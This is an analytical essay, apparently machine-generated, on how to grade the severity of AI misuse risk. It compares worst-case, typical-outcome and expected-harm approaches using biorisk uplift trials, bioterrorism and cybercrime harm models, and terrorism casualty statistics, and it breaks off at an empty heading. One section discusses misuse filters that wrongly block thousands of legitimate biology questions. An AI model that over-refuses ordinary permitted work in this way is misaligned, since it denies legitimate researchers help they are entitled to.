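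The Council therefore still required agencies to look beyond the most likely outcome. In Sunstein's summary, the replacement rule made them consider improbable events unless those events were entirely remote and speculative. His oil spill example understates that rule. He suggests that an agency free to ignore the worst case would not have to investigate a catastrophic spill before opening a wildlife estuary to supertankers. But supertankers had already caused large spills, so an agency could hardly dismiss another one as conjecture.

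The change reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a proposed ski resort in Okanogan County, Washington. Opponents feared that development would devastate the local mule deer herd. The Forest Service had considered some bad outcomes but refused to analyse the worst one, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that it had to. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that the Act did not require a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had been entitled to change its regulation.

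Sunstein reads the judgment as a sign that the justices understood probability neglect. He may be right, but the justices were deciding what the law required, not whether worst-case analysis leads to better decisions. The replacement rule remained in force, with revisions, until the Council repealed all its regulations under the Act in 2025.

For AI misuse, the 1986 rule suggests a way to exclude speculation without setting a minimum probability. An assessor would need scientific evidence that an attack could happen, but would not have to calculate how often. This would exclude the scenario in which a polite email leads to thousands of deaths. It would not settle whether to include a pandemic started by a novice with an AI model, because researchers disagree about what the evidence shows.

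### From a model's answer to a finished attack

People who doubt the gravest claims about AI misuse often point out that a model's help is only one part of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024), a review of the research available at the time, makes this argument about biology. It considers the worry that language models would give people information and help them plan, and the worry that specialised biological tools would help them design something new. For both, it calls for researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps from the model's output to the harm. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release what they have made.

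Peppin and colleagues found that many of the existing studies were speculative or had weak methods, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is nearly two years old, so it is of little use in judging newer models. The advice to study the whole chain remains more useful, and people who grade by the worst credible outcome can follow it too, since they also have to show that each step is feasible.

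In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, for example in email filters and in software that finds and repairs security flaws. Their reason is that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A deceptive email to a company's accountant, for instance, may look exactly like a genuine one. If those outside defences work, the usual harm will be much smaller than one would expect from the model's abilities.

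This reasoning is more convincing for frequent, limited crimes than for rare disasters. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 deceptive emails prevents most of the losses, and the company can improve it after each failure, but a system that stops 99 out of 100 attempts to start a pandemic may still allow the one that kills millions.

The most direct evidence about the practical steps comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

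A trial with nine successes can't rule out a large effect. If AI had really doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more data, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate is roughly 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

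A modest gain on each task could add up to a larger one over a whole sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The trial showed no such gain in completed sequences, but it was too small to rule one out.

The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't measure how much later models can help. It also doesn't measure how much models help trained biologists or organised groups, who might already know how to do the laboratory work and instead want a model to solve a design problem that no novice would reach. And the trial covered only some of the steps needed to cause harm, since the participants worked openly in an equipped laboratory and did not have to harm anyone with what they produced.

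The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is a poor basis for grading the severity of biological misuse in general.

### The costs of grading too high

Critics of grading every capability by its worst outcome argue that it leads to some unnecessary caution, which burdens legitimate users and can weaken protection against more common harms.

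In biology, a filter meant to stop misuse can also block a lot of legitimate research. Suppose a company receives a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Each month it will stop 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, including some from people working on vaccines. This may be justified if one of the 95 would have led to a pandemic, but it isn't if nearly all of them would have ended in a failed experiment.

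In Sunstein's comparable example from agriculture, strict regulation of genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage, but it could also deprive extremely poor people of cheap food. Other scholars had cited these crops and nuclear power as cases where maximin should apply. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a reason for caution about applying such arguments to specific problems.

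Companies can also direct safeguards at the wrong harms. A company that assigns its best staff to preventing an attack on the electricity grid has fewer people to deal with the payment fraud its customers face every day. Precautions can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Mueller and Stewart (2011) attribute 2,300 additional road deaths in the United States by the end of 2003 to people avoiding flying out of fear or because of the extra security checks. Fear alone may have caused many of these deaths, so they should not all be attributed to the precautions.

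Finally, people who repeatedly warn of disasters that don't happen can lose their credibility. Rudy Giuliani, the mayor of New York in 2001, later recalled that he and every other security expert had expected dozens of attacks like the one on 11 September. British officials had a similar problem with swine flu in 2009. If an AI company gives its highest grade to one model after another and nothing terrible follows, staff and customers may stop taking the grade seriously, even when it is right.

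These drawbacks are plausible, but the critics have measured them much better in counterterrorism than in AI. A company could reduce some of them without lowering its severity grades, for example by letting verified researchers use a less restricted model, or by publishing the probability beside the worst case so that a year without serious harm doesn't look like a failed prediction.

### When the usual result is failure

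If failed attempts count, the most likely harm from a difficult crime is usually zero, and a model can help criminals a great deal without changing that. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than nine in ten people in each group did not complete the core sequence. The grade would stay at zero until a model raised the success rate from 6.6% to more than 50%, so a model that made success seven times as likely would get the same grade as one that had no effect.

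A grade based on the most likely outcome could jump for no good reason. Between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, the success rate in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack rose from three in ten to six in ten, perhaps partly by luck. That was enough to change the most likely result from an incomplete attack to a complete takeover.

Grading by the typical *successful* attempt leaves out failed attempts that cause no harm, but it requires a record of successes, such as the long one for payment fraud. For an attack that nobody has completed, analysts have to estimate from something that looks similar, as British planners did when they based their emerging disease scenario on SARS and then faced Covid-19. Even with a good record, the typical success may be a poor guide to total harm if a few exceptional attacks cause most of it.

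The usual outcome also changes when more people become able to try. Suppose that 1,000 skilled thieves each steal $1m a year, for a total of $1bn. An AI model then allows 9,000 novices to join in, each stealing $10,000 a year. The typical theft falls from $1m to $10,000, while the total rises to $1.09bn. An analyst who graded the model by the typical theft would conclude that the crime was now a hundred times less severe, even though victims lost an extra $90m.

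## The case for grading by expected harm

In the example of the 9,000 novice thieves, expected harm would reflect the extra $90m because it depends on total losses, not on the size of a typical theft. Its supporters argue that the other reference points discard too much information. Grading by the worst credible outcome leaves out how probable that outcome is, and grading by the usual outcome leaves out how bad the exceptions are, while an average includes both.

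Averaging also treats every death equally, whether it happens in a common crime or a rare catastrophe. Some people will object that a disaster that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths, since it may also cause hospitals, governments and economies to collapse. An analyst can partly answer this by counting that extra damage as harm, though it is hard to estimate.

### Calculating the harm that AI adds

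In symbols, the calculation that Anterola and colleagues make for each type of attack is:

harm added by AI = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is attempts per year, P the probability of success and H the average harm per success, with AI (1) and without it (0).

In this invented example, criminals send deceptive emails to small companies to steal payments. Without AI, they make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and the average theft is $100,000. The table shows what happens if AI raises each factor by half, first separately and then together.

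| What AI changes | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Average loss | Yearly harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $20m | $0 |
| Attempts | 15,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $30m | $10m |
| Success rate | 10,000 | 3% | $100,000 | $30m | $10m |
| Loss per theft | 10,000 | 2% | $150,000 | $30m | $10m |
| All three | 15,000 | 3% | $150,000 | $67.5m | $47.5m |

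Each change adds $10m on its own, but together they add $47.5m because the factors multiply. A company that tested only whether its model made criminals more successful would find $10m of that increase.

A grade based on the most likely outcome would stay at zero, because most attempts fail in every row. Even the typical theft may not change when the average loss rises. The average would rise by $50,000 if each of the 200 thefts brought in that much more, but also if one brought in another $10m and the other 199 stayed the same.

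An attack's success rate is the product of the probabilities of its steps, but attackers may have several ways to complete one step. If they can enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each method works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). An analyst who considered only one method would underestimate the danger.

Anterola and colleagues finally adjust the harm for how the company releases the model. They multiply it by 1 if anyone can pay to use the model through the company's servers, by less than 1 if the company restricts access, and possibly by more than 1 if it publishes the weights.

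### From risk limits to a six-step method

The idea of setting direct limits on AI risk comes from older industries. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed similar *risk thresholds* for AI, which would set the likelihood and severity of harm that a company may accept.

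Anterola and colleagues credit Koessler and colleagues with recommending expected harm as the natural measure for misuse. Expected harm is an average, but a risk threshold doesn't have to use one. One threshold that Koessler and colleagues suggest would limit how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A model could stay within this limit on the chance of a large loss and still add a great deal of harm through smaller crimes.

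Anterola and colleagues take their procedure from Murray and colleagues, who published a six-step method in 2025 for SaferAI, a research organisation. An analyst who follows it has to:

1. define the scenarios, including the attacker, the target and the method;
2. build a model of how each attack leads to harm;
3. estimate the risk without AI;
4. choose test results that indicate how much an AI model could help;
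5. estimate how much that help would change each part of the attack;
6. combine the results into an overall estimate.

The fourth and fifth steps connect a model's test scores to real-world harm. Where there is little data, Murray and colleagues use estimates from structured surveys of experts. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each input's range. This gives a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

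### A figure for cyberattacks but none for biology

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten types of attack, from simple fraud by unskilled criminals to operations by states. They start from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500bn a year. They calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9bn a year, or almost 14%, if anyone could pay to use it.

About 73% of the added harm, or $49.65bn, comes from common attacks such as deceptive emails and off-the-shelf malicious software. More skilled attackers account for the remaining $18.25bn. The calculation assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7bn.

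Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative. They chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten baseline figures to add up to $500bn, so the large share of common attacks is an assumption rather than a finding. They also did not run the simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the $67.9bn has no proper uncertainty range.

A more important limitation for grading severity is that the calculation accounts for AI leading to more attacks and making some of them more likely to succeed, but not for AI making a successful attack more destructive. The total therefore leaves out the possibility that AI lets someone cause a blackout that nobody could have caused before, which is what people who grade by the worst credible outcome fear most.

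They compare the total with the $1bn threshold in California's law, though they acknowledge that the law counts damage from a single incident while their figure covers a whole year. They estimate that to stay below $1bn, the company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. But $1bn is only 0.2% of $500bn, so any popular technology that made cybercriminals slightly more productive would exceed the threshold. Exceeding it is therefore weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous.

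For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues set out the structure of the calculation but decline to put numbers in it. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against records of past crimes, but Anterola and colleagues see no comparable way to check an estimate for an attack that has never happened.

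Anterola and colleagues found no test of AI models' biological capabilities that covers the whole process of an attack, is hard enough that the best models don't already score near the maximum, and has been validated by several organisations. Models do best on stages that depend on information, while materials and practical skill still limit what an attacker can do. If AI raised the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, it would at most double the chance of a successful attack. Anterola and colleagues warn that better tools are weakening the practical barriers, so this protection may not last.

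### Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti (2025) puts numbers on a biological risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, considers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as a disease outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, so the total risk from biological misuse would be higher.

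His model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people with the education and money × share who could do the laboratory work × share who could overcome the practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack starts an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He compares the present with a future in which AI has two effects. It raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. These are his central values, with the change due to AI after the arrow:

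| Input | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, he assumes a 20% chance that an attack starts an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

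The quality of the evidence varies widely between inputs. Righetti had good data on the number of people, which he estimated by scaling up American degree statistics to the world. For most other inputs, he used *reference classes*, groups of past events similar enough to suggest a probability. To judge how long attackers would persist in the laboratory, he looked at terrorist plots and concluded that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. He checked this against how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

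Rates varied widely across the reference classes for practical success. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 26% of lone individuals succeeded. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, but 18 of 23 major heists succeeded.

The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Past biological cases suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people per year, while a comparison with assassination attempts and other violence suggested 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03 for science graduates. He gave less weight to a survey of experts and forecasters, whose answers ranged from 0.01 to 100, because some answers seemed unreasonably high.

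He based the 20% chance of an epidemic largely on private conversations with experts. He reached that figure by multiplying three rough judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%. He estimated the number of deaths from records of natural epidemics.

In Righetti's 100,000 simulations, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% with it (0.15% to 13%), before any new safeguards. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). At $8.75m per life, the additional 12,000 deaths equal a loss of about $100bn a year.

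Multiplying the central values gives a yearly chance of 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. If the only change were the one a laboratory trial would measure, with 11% of science graduates able to do the laboratory work instead of 1%, the chance would be 0.47%. About two-thirds of the increase therefore depends on Righetti's further assumptions that AI also helps the other groups and that more people try once success is easier. Both assumptions are plausible, but the trial would not test them.

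Righetti also considers a future in which AI or another technology helps people find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%. But expected deaths reach 52,000, because the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. An analyst who counted only successful attacks would hardly notice the difference.

### How much the worst epidemics contribute

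Righetti's figures for expected deaths are medians, but expected harm is a mean, and a few simulations with enormous death tolls can pull the mean far above the median. He assumes that many of his inputs follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. If the final results do too, his ranges imply means of roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, four times his headline figure.

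In most of the estimates Righetti used from records of natural epidemics, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. These epidemics are very rare, but they probably account for more than half of the average.

Righetti's own range is less extreme, with a 5% chance that an epidemic kills more than 10 million people. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, the worst 5% of outcomes still account for about 40% of the expected deaths. An analyst who left those outcomes out as too unlikely would underestimate the expected deaths by that much.

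### What other forecasters thought

Six experts and five *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimates were that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. (GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the rise in the chance of an epidemic as Righetti's own conclusion.) The medians are close to his estimates, but some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasons, which may have drawn their answers towards his.

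In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey without showing participants Righetti's estimates. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

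These figures are higher than Righetti's even though an epidemic has to be ten times as large to count. One reason may be that the survey covered any epidemic caused by people, while his model covers only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because Righetti worked on both and used the survey in his model.

The survey also measures the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, which isn't enough to calculate expected harm. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in that chance adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, but it would add 120,000 if such epidemics killed 10 million people on average.

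According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants thought safeguards could bring the risk back close to its original level. They also expected AI to gain the relevant abilities no earlier than 2030, although it already had some of them. Experts who misjudge AI's current abilities may also misjudge how people will use it.

Forecasters were later able to check one of the inputs against evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares their predictions with the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing the laboratory tasks. Superforecasters had predicted the results better than the biology experts. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large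 epidemic.

They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of an epidemic would only double. That seems reasonable, since many people who can do the laboratory work don't want to hurt anyone, and some who do want to would fail for other reasons.

### The inputs are guesses

Critics can fairly say that a calculation doesn't turn guesses into evidence, and many of the inputs come from a field that Peppin and colleagues found speculative. Multiplying the guesses together also increases the uncertainty. The reviewers' ranges for Righetti's model span a factor of about ten for the number of people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for deaths.

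Supporters reply that the alternatives also rely on guesses about which outcomes are too unlikely to count or how often attacks succeed. An explicit model at least lets other people see and replace the guesses, and Righetti published an online calculator for this purpose.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unstated judgement, but a weaker one to someone who thinks nobody knows the risk. Anterola and colleagues decline to give a biological figure, which prevents officials from quoting one without its range. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and declining to estimate the risk doesn't make that decision easier.

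Estimates of how much AI multiplies a risk are often more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. If Righetti's 20% chance that an attack starts an epidemic should really be 10%, his final probabilities with and without AI both halve, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. Errors in inputs that AI doesn't affect mostly cancel out of the comparison. His model therefore supports the claim that AI could raise the risk several times over better than it supports the 1% yearly estimate. But a regulator often needs the absolute number, because a negligible risk may still be negligible even if AI multiplies it by seven.

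### An average can hide a catastrophe

As with Capabilities A and B, the average doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Most of the $67.9bn in cyber losses that Anterola and colleagues estimate would come every year, from many small attacks. In Righetti's model, about 99 years out of 100 would pass without an epidemic, and in the other year millions of people might die. Police, insurers and hospitals would have to prepare very differently for these two patterns of harm.

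A possible catastrophe can also be hard to see in a total of expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1tn loss amounts to $1bn a year in expected harm. If a company added that to the $67.9bn from cybercrime, its total would rise by less than 2%.

Supporters can answer much of this objection by reporting each type of attack separately and giving the probability of losses above several sizes, as engineers do. But they then concede that expected harm is not enough by itself. An average calculated from past attacks may also be wrong if the harm has a heavy tail, because the record may not yet include the events that account for much of it.

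### When the model itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a deeper problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with low probabilities and high stakes. When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the probability it gives. The true risk then has two parts:

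P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

For example, an analyst might calculate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack. There is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and in that case the real probability is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the overall probability.

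Mistakes can also make an estimate too high, but allowing for them can raise a very small estimate many times over and lower it only slightly. If the flawed calculation had instead hidden the fact that the attack was impossible, the overall probability would fall only from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million. General Electric's claim that a reactor shutdown would fail less than once in 400 trillion times shows how absurdly small an estimate can become when nobody allows for mistakes.

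The objection weakens estimates like Righetti's less, because they are much larger and already have wide ranges. If there is a 10% chance that his model is wrong and the present yearly risk is really 1%, the overall estimate rises from 0.15% to about 0.24%, which is noticeably higher but still well within his range.

His report also contains a small example of the problem. He writes that he raised the novices' chance of overcoming practical obstacles to 50%, but his main table uses 26% and his summary 33%. The summary tables label these figures as the share of people who would be caught, while the calculations treat them as the share who would succeed. Using 50% for novices would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI from about 1.1% to 2%.

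An error in the structure of a model can matter more than an error in one number. Several reviewers pointed out that people who are good at laboratory work may also be good at planning. Suppose 10% of people can do each. If the skills are unrelated, only 1% can do both, but if the same people have both skills, 10% can. Righetti used his judgement to adjust his estimates for this overlap. A simulation that varied each input independently would produce a range that was too low, however many times it ran.

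Analysts can allow for model error by adding an explicit probability that they are wrong, comparing models built by different teams, and acting on the high end of the range. Anterola and colleagues take the last approach in their plan for a future biological threshold. Developers would need stronger safeguards if AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a fixed factor, perhaps two, at the 90th percentile of simulations. But using the 90th percentile protects only against uncertainty included in the model.

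### Setting thresholds instead of deciding releases

Koessler and colleagues propose a more modest use for these estimates. They want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use risk models to identify the capabilities that would push a system past that level, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. Companies would use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for those thresholds or for deciding whether to release a model.

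Under Righetti's central values, each additional percentage point of science graduates who can do the laboratory work adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A regulator who would tolerate an increase of 0.1 percentage points could therefore set the threshold at a rise of about three percentage points in a laboratory trial's success rate. The people who run the trial would only have to measure laboratory success, not estimate how many graduates want to start an epidemic.

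That estimate would still affect the threshold. Righetti's range for the share of capable graduates who would try goes from one-tenth of his central value to ten times that value, so the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32 percentage points. A trial of 153 people, like the one by Hong and colleagues, could not reliably detect a rise of three percentage points.

The proposal still has advantages. A company that sets its limit before it has a finished model to sell will find it harder to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. It can also compare cyber and biological dangers on the same scale and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. Outsiders have time to criticise the calculation, and the company can revise the limit as better evidence appears.

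Anterola and colleagues also use expected harm to inform thresholds, but their cyber threshold hardly depends on it. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack under fixed conditions, and they say this threshold would stay the same even if their dollar figures changed. They use the calculation mainly to explain why the ability matters and how much a company would have to restrict access.

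The threshold requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. With the chosen method of calculating the interval, however, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so one lucky run would still be enough.

Companies would also have a reason to estimate low. In the example above, a company that assumed one-tenth as many graduates would try could raise its own threshold tenfold, and nobody could prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive and consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who set the limit but let each company choose its own inputs would leave much of that decision to the companies.

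## How far the worst attacks exceed the typical ones

The choice of reference point would matter much less if the worst attacks were only a few times as harmful as typical ones. A thief who usually steals $1,000 and once steals $3,000 would get a similar grade whichever reference point was used. The grades differ widely when harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events are large enough to account for much of the total. Terrorism has one of the longest records for testing whether attacks follow this pattern.

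### How a heavy tail changes each reference point

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability that a loss is larger than x is:

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^a

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. One loss in 100 is larger than 10 when a is 2, compared with one in 10 when a is 1. The median loss is 2^(1/a), and one loss in 1,000 is larger than 1,000^(1/a). The mean loss is a ÷ (a − 1) when a is greater than 1.

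| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | 1-in-1,000 loss | Share of all harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 32 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | about 534 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | 1,000 | undefined |

Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 barely changes the median, but it multiplies the mean by more than five and the 1-in-1,000 loss by almost 17. If two crimes had these exponents, an analyst who graded them by their typical successful attack would call them about equally severe.

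The Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so the maximum credible harm depends on the probability below which the analyst stops treating an attack as credible. Moving that cutoff from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the maximum from 32 to 316 if the exponent is 2, but from 534 to about 35,000 if the exponent is 1.1, which gives a heavier tail. Two analysts who disagree about what is credible will therefore disagree much more about severity when the tail is heavy.

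Expected harm includes the rare, worst events, but a record of past events may contain none of them. With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, which cause two-thirds of the harm. The average loss in such a record would be about 3.8, compared with a true mean of 11.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to raise it again. Real losses are limited by the number of people and the amount of property that exist, but the average then depends on that limit. With an exponent of 1, the mean is 7.9 if losses are capped at 1,000 and 14.8 if they are capped at one million. Calculating expected harm for such a crime therefore requires first estimating the worst case.

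### Deaths from terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, measured how heavy the tail of terrorism is. They used a database of attacks around the world from 1968 to June 2006, in which 9,101 attacks had killed at least one person. The average was 4.35 deaths, while the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. (The database counts the attacks on New York, Washington and Shanksville that day as three events.)

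The researchers found that 12 deaths was the threshold above which a Pareto curve fitted the data well. The curve for the 547 attacks above that threshold had an exponent of about 1.4, as defined here. Clauset and colleagues report it as 2.38 because they describe the curve by its density, which adds one to the exponent.

If the fitted curve is right, those 547 severe attacks, 6% of the total, caused about 60% of the deaths. The New York attack, the single worst, caused about 7% of the deaths.

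Models that concentrate on ordinary attacks can fail to predict how deadly the worst ones are. Clauset and colleagues adapted an existing statistical model to predict deaths from terrorist attacks. The original model used factors such as a country's income and political system to predict how often terrorists would attack it. The adapted model never predicted as many as ten deaths in one attack.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was an outlier. They removed it from a dataset of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and drew thousands of random samples from the rest. For each sample, they fitted a curve to the severe attacks and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. Their estimate was the average of these probabilities.

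They repeated this with two other heavy-tailed curves, on which very large attacks eventually become rarer than on a Pareto curve:

| Curve fitted to the severe attacks | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, at least 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Pareto, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
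| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

None of these figures is close to zero, so Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack's size was not a statistical outlier. The next largest attack in the data, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500 people. Before September 2001, someone who treated the worst attack so far as the worst credible one would have underestimated the danger several times over. The smaller attacks were a better guide, since Clauset and Woodard found a similar probability when they used only data from before that date.

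The existence of a heavy tail is more certain than the shape of the curve. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal curve for their data. The 2013 analysis could not rule it out, and the log-normal curve gives an estimated chance about a third of the Pareto figure. The difference would grow for larger attacks, for which there are no data. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the Pareto curve implies roughly a 1% yearly chance of one that kills 10,000 people, but no attack in the data was even a third as deadly.

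Some kinds of terrorism may have no usable average death toll. For international attacks, where the attacker and the target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard's fitted exponent is 0.93 in the terms used here. Taken literally, that exponent means the expected number of deaths per attack is infinite. These attacks make up only 12% of the data, yet the estimated chance that one of them would be as large as the New York attack was 48%, higher than the estimate for all attacks together. A subset can't really have a higher chance than the whole set, but the two estimates come from separate fits. The mismatch shows how much the result depends on which attacks an analyst groups together.

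The method also treats attacks as independent results of one process that doesn't change over time. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense. Their data reflect police and intelligence work to prevent attacks, so the estimates depend on prevention staying about as good as it was. *The Annals of Applied Statistics* published several responses with the paper. One of them, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objected to predicting rare events from past history alone and asked what such methods can contribute to policy.

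Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, noted that the overall pattern of attacks is regular, although individual attacks depend heavily on chance and local politics. They took this regularity as a sign that the frequency of much smaller attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones. That inference is reasonable while terrorists keep using similar methods, but it is weaker for an attack that works differently, because a record made up mostly of bombings and shootings can't show how many people a contagious disease would kill.

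### Sarin and anthrax

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour, killing about a dozen people. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five. Governments had long feared that either agent could kill thousands of people in a city.

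The database used by Clauset and colleagues contains only 19 chemical or biological attacks that killed or injured anyone, with an average of 274 casualties. Nearly all of these casualties come from the Tokyo attack, which is listed with 5,012. The other 18 attacks average about 11. The fitted exponent is 0.5, which indicates the heaviest tail of any weapon type, but Clauset and colleagues warn that so few cases make the fit unreliable and that the Tokyo figure is too high.

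A critic of worst-case grading could fairly cite both attacks as evidence that dangerous materials don't guarantee a disaster. The cult had money and scientifically trained members, yet it killed fewer people than many bombers have. Clauset and Woodard add that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been so rare at every size that explosives and firearms contributed more to the overall danger.

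But two small death tolls are not enough to show that such attacks can't kill many more people. If one in ten successful chemical or biological attacks killed thousands of people, there would still be an 81% chance that neither of two successful attacks did. Neither agent spreads from person to person as a pandemic virus does, so these cases also provide little evidence about the epidemics in Righetti's estimate.

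### WannaCry and NotPetya

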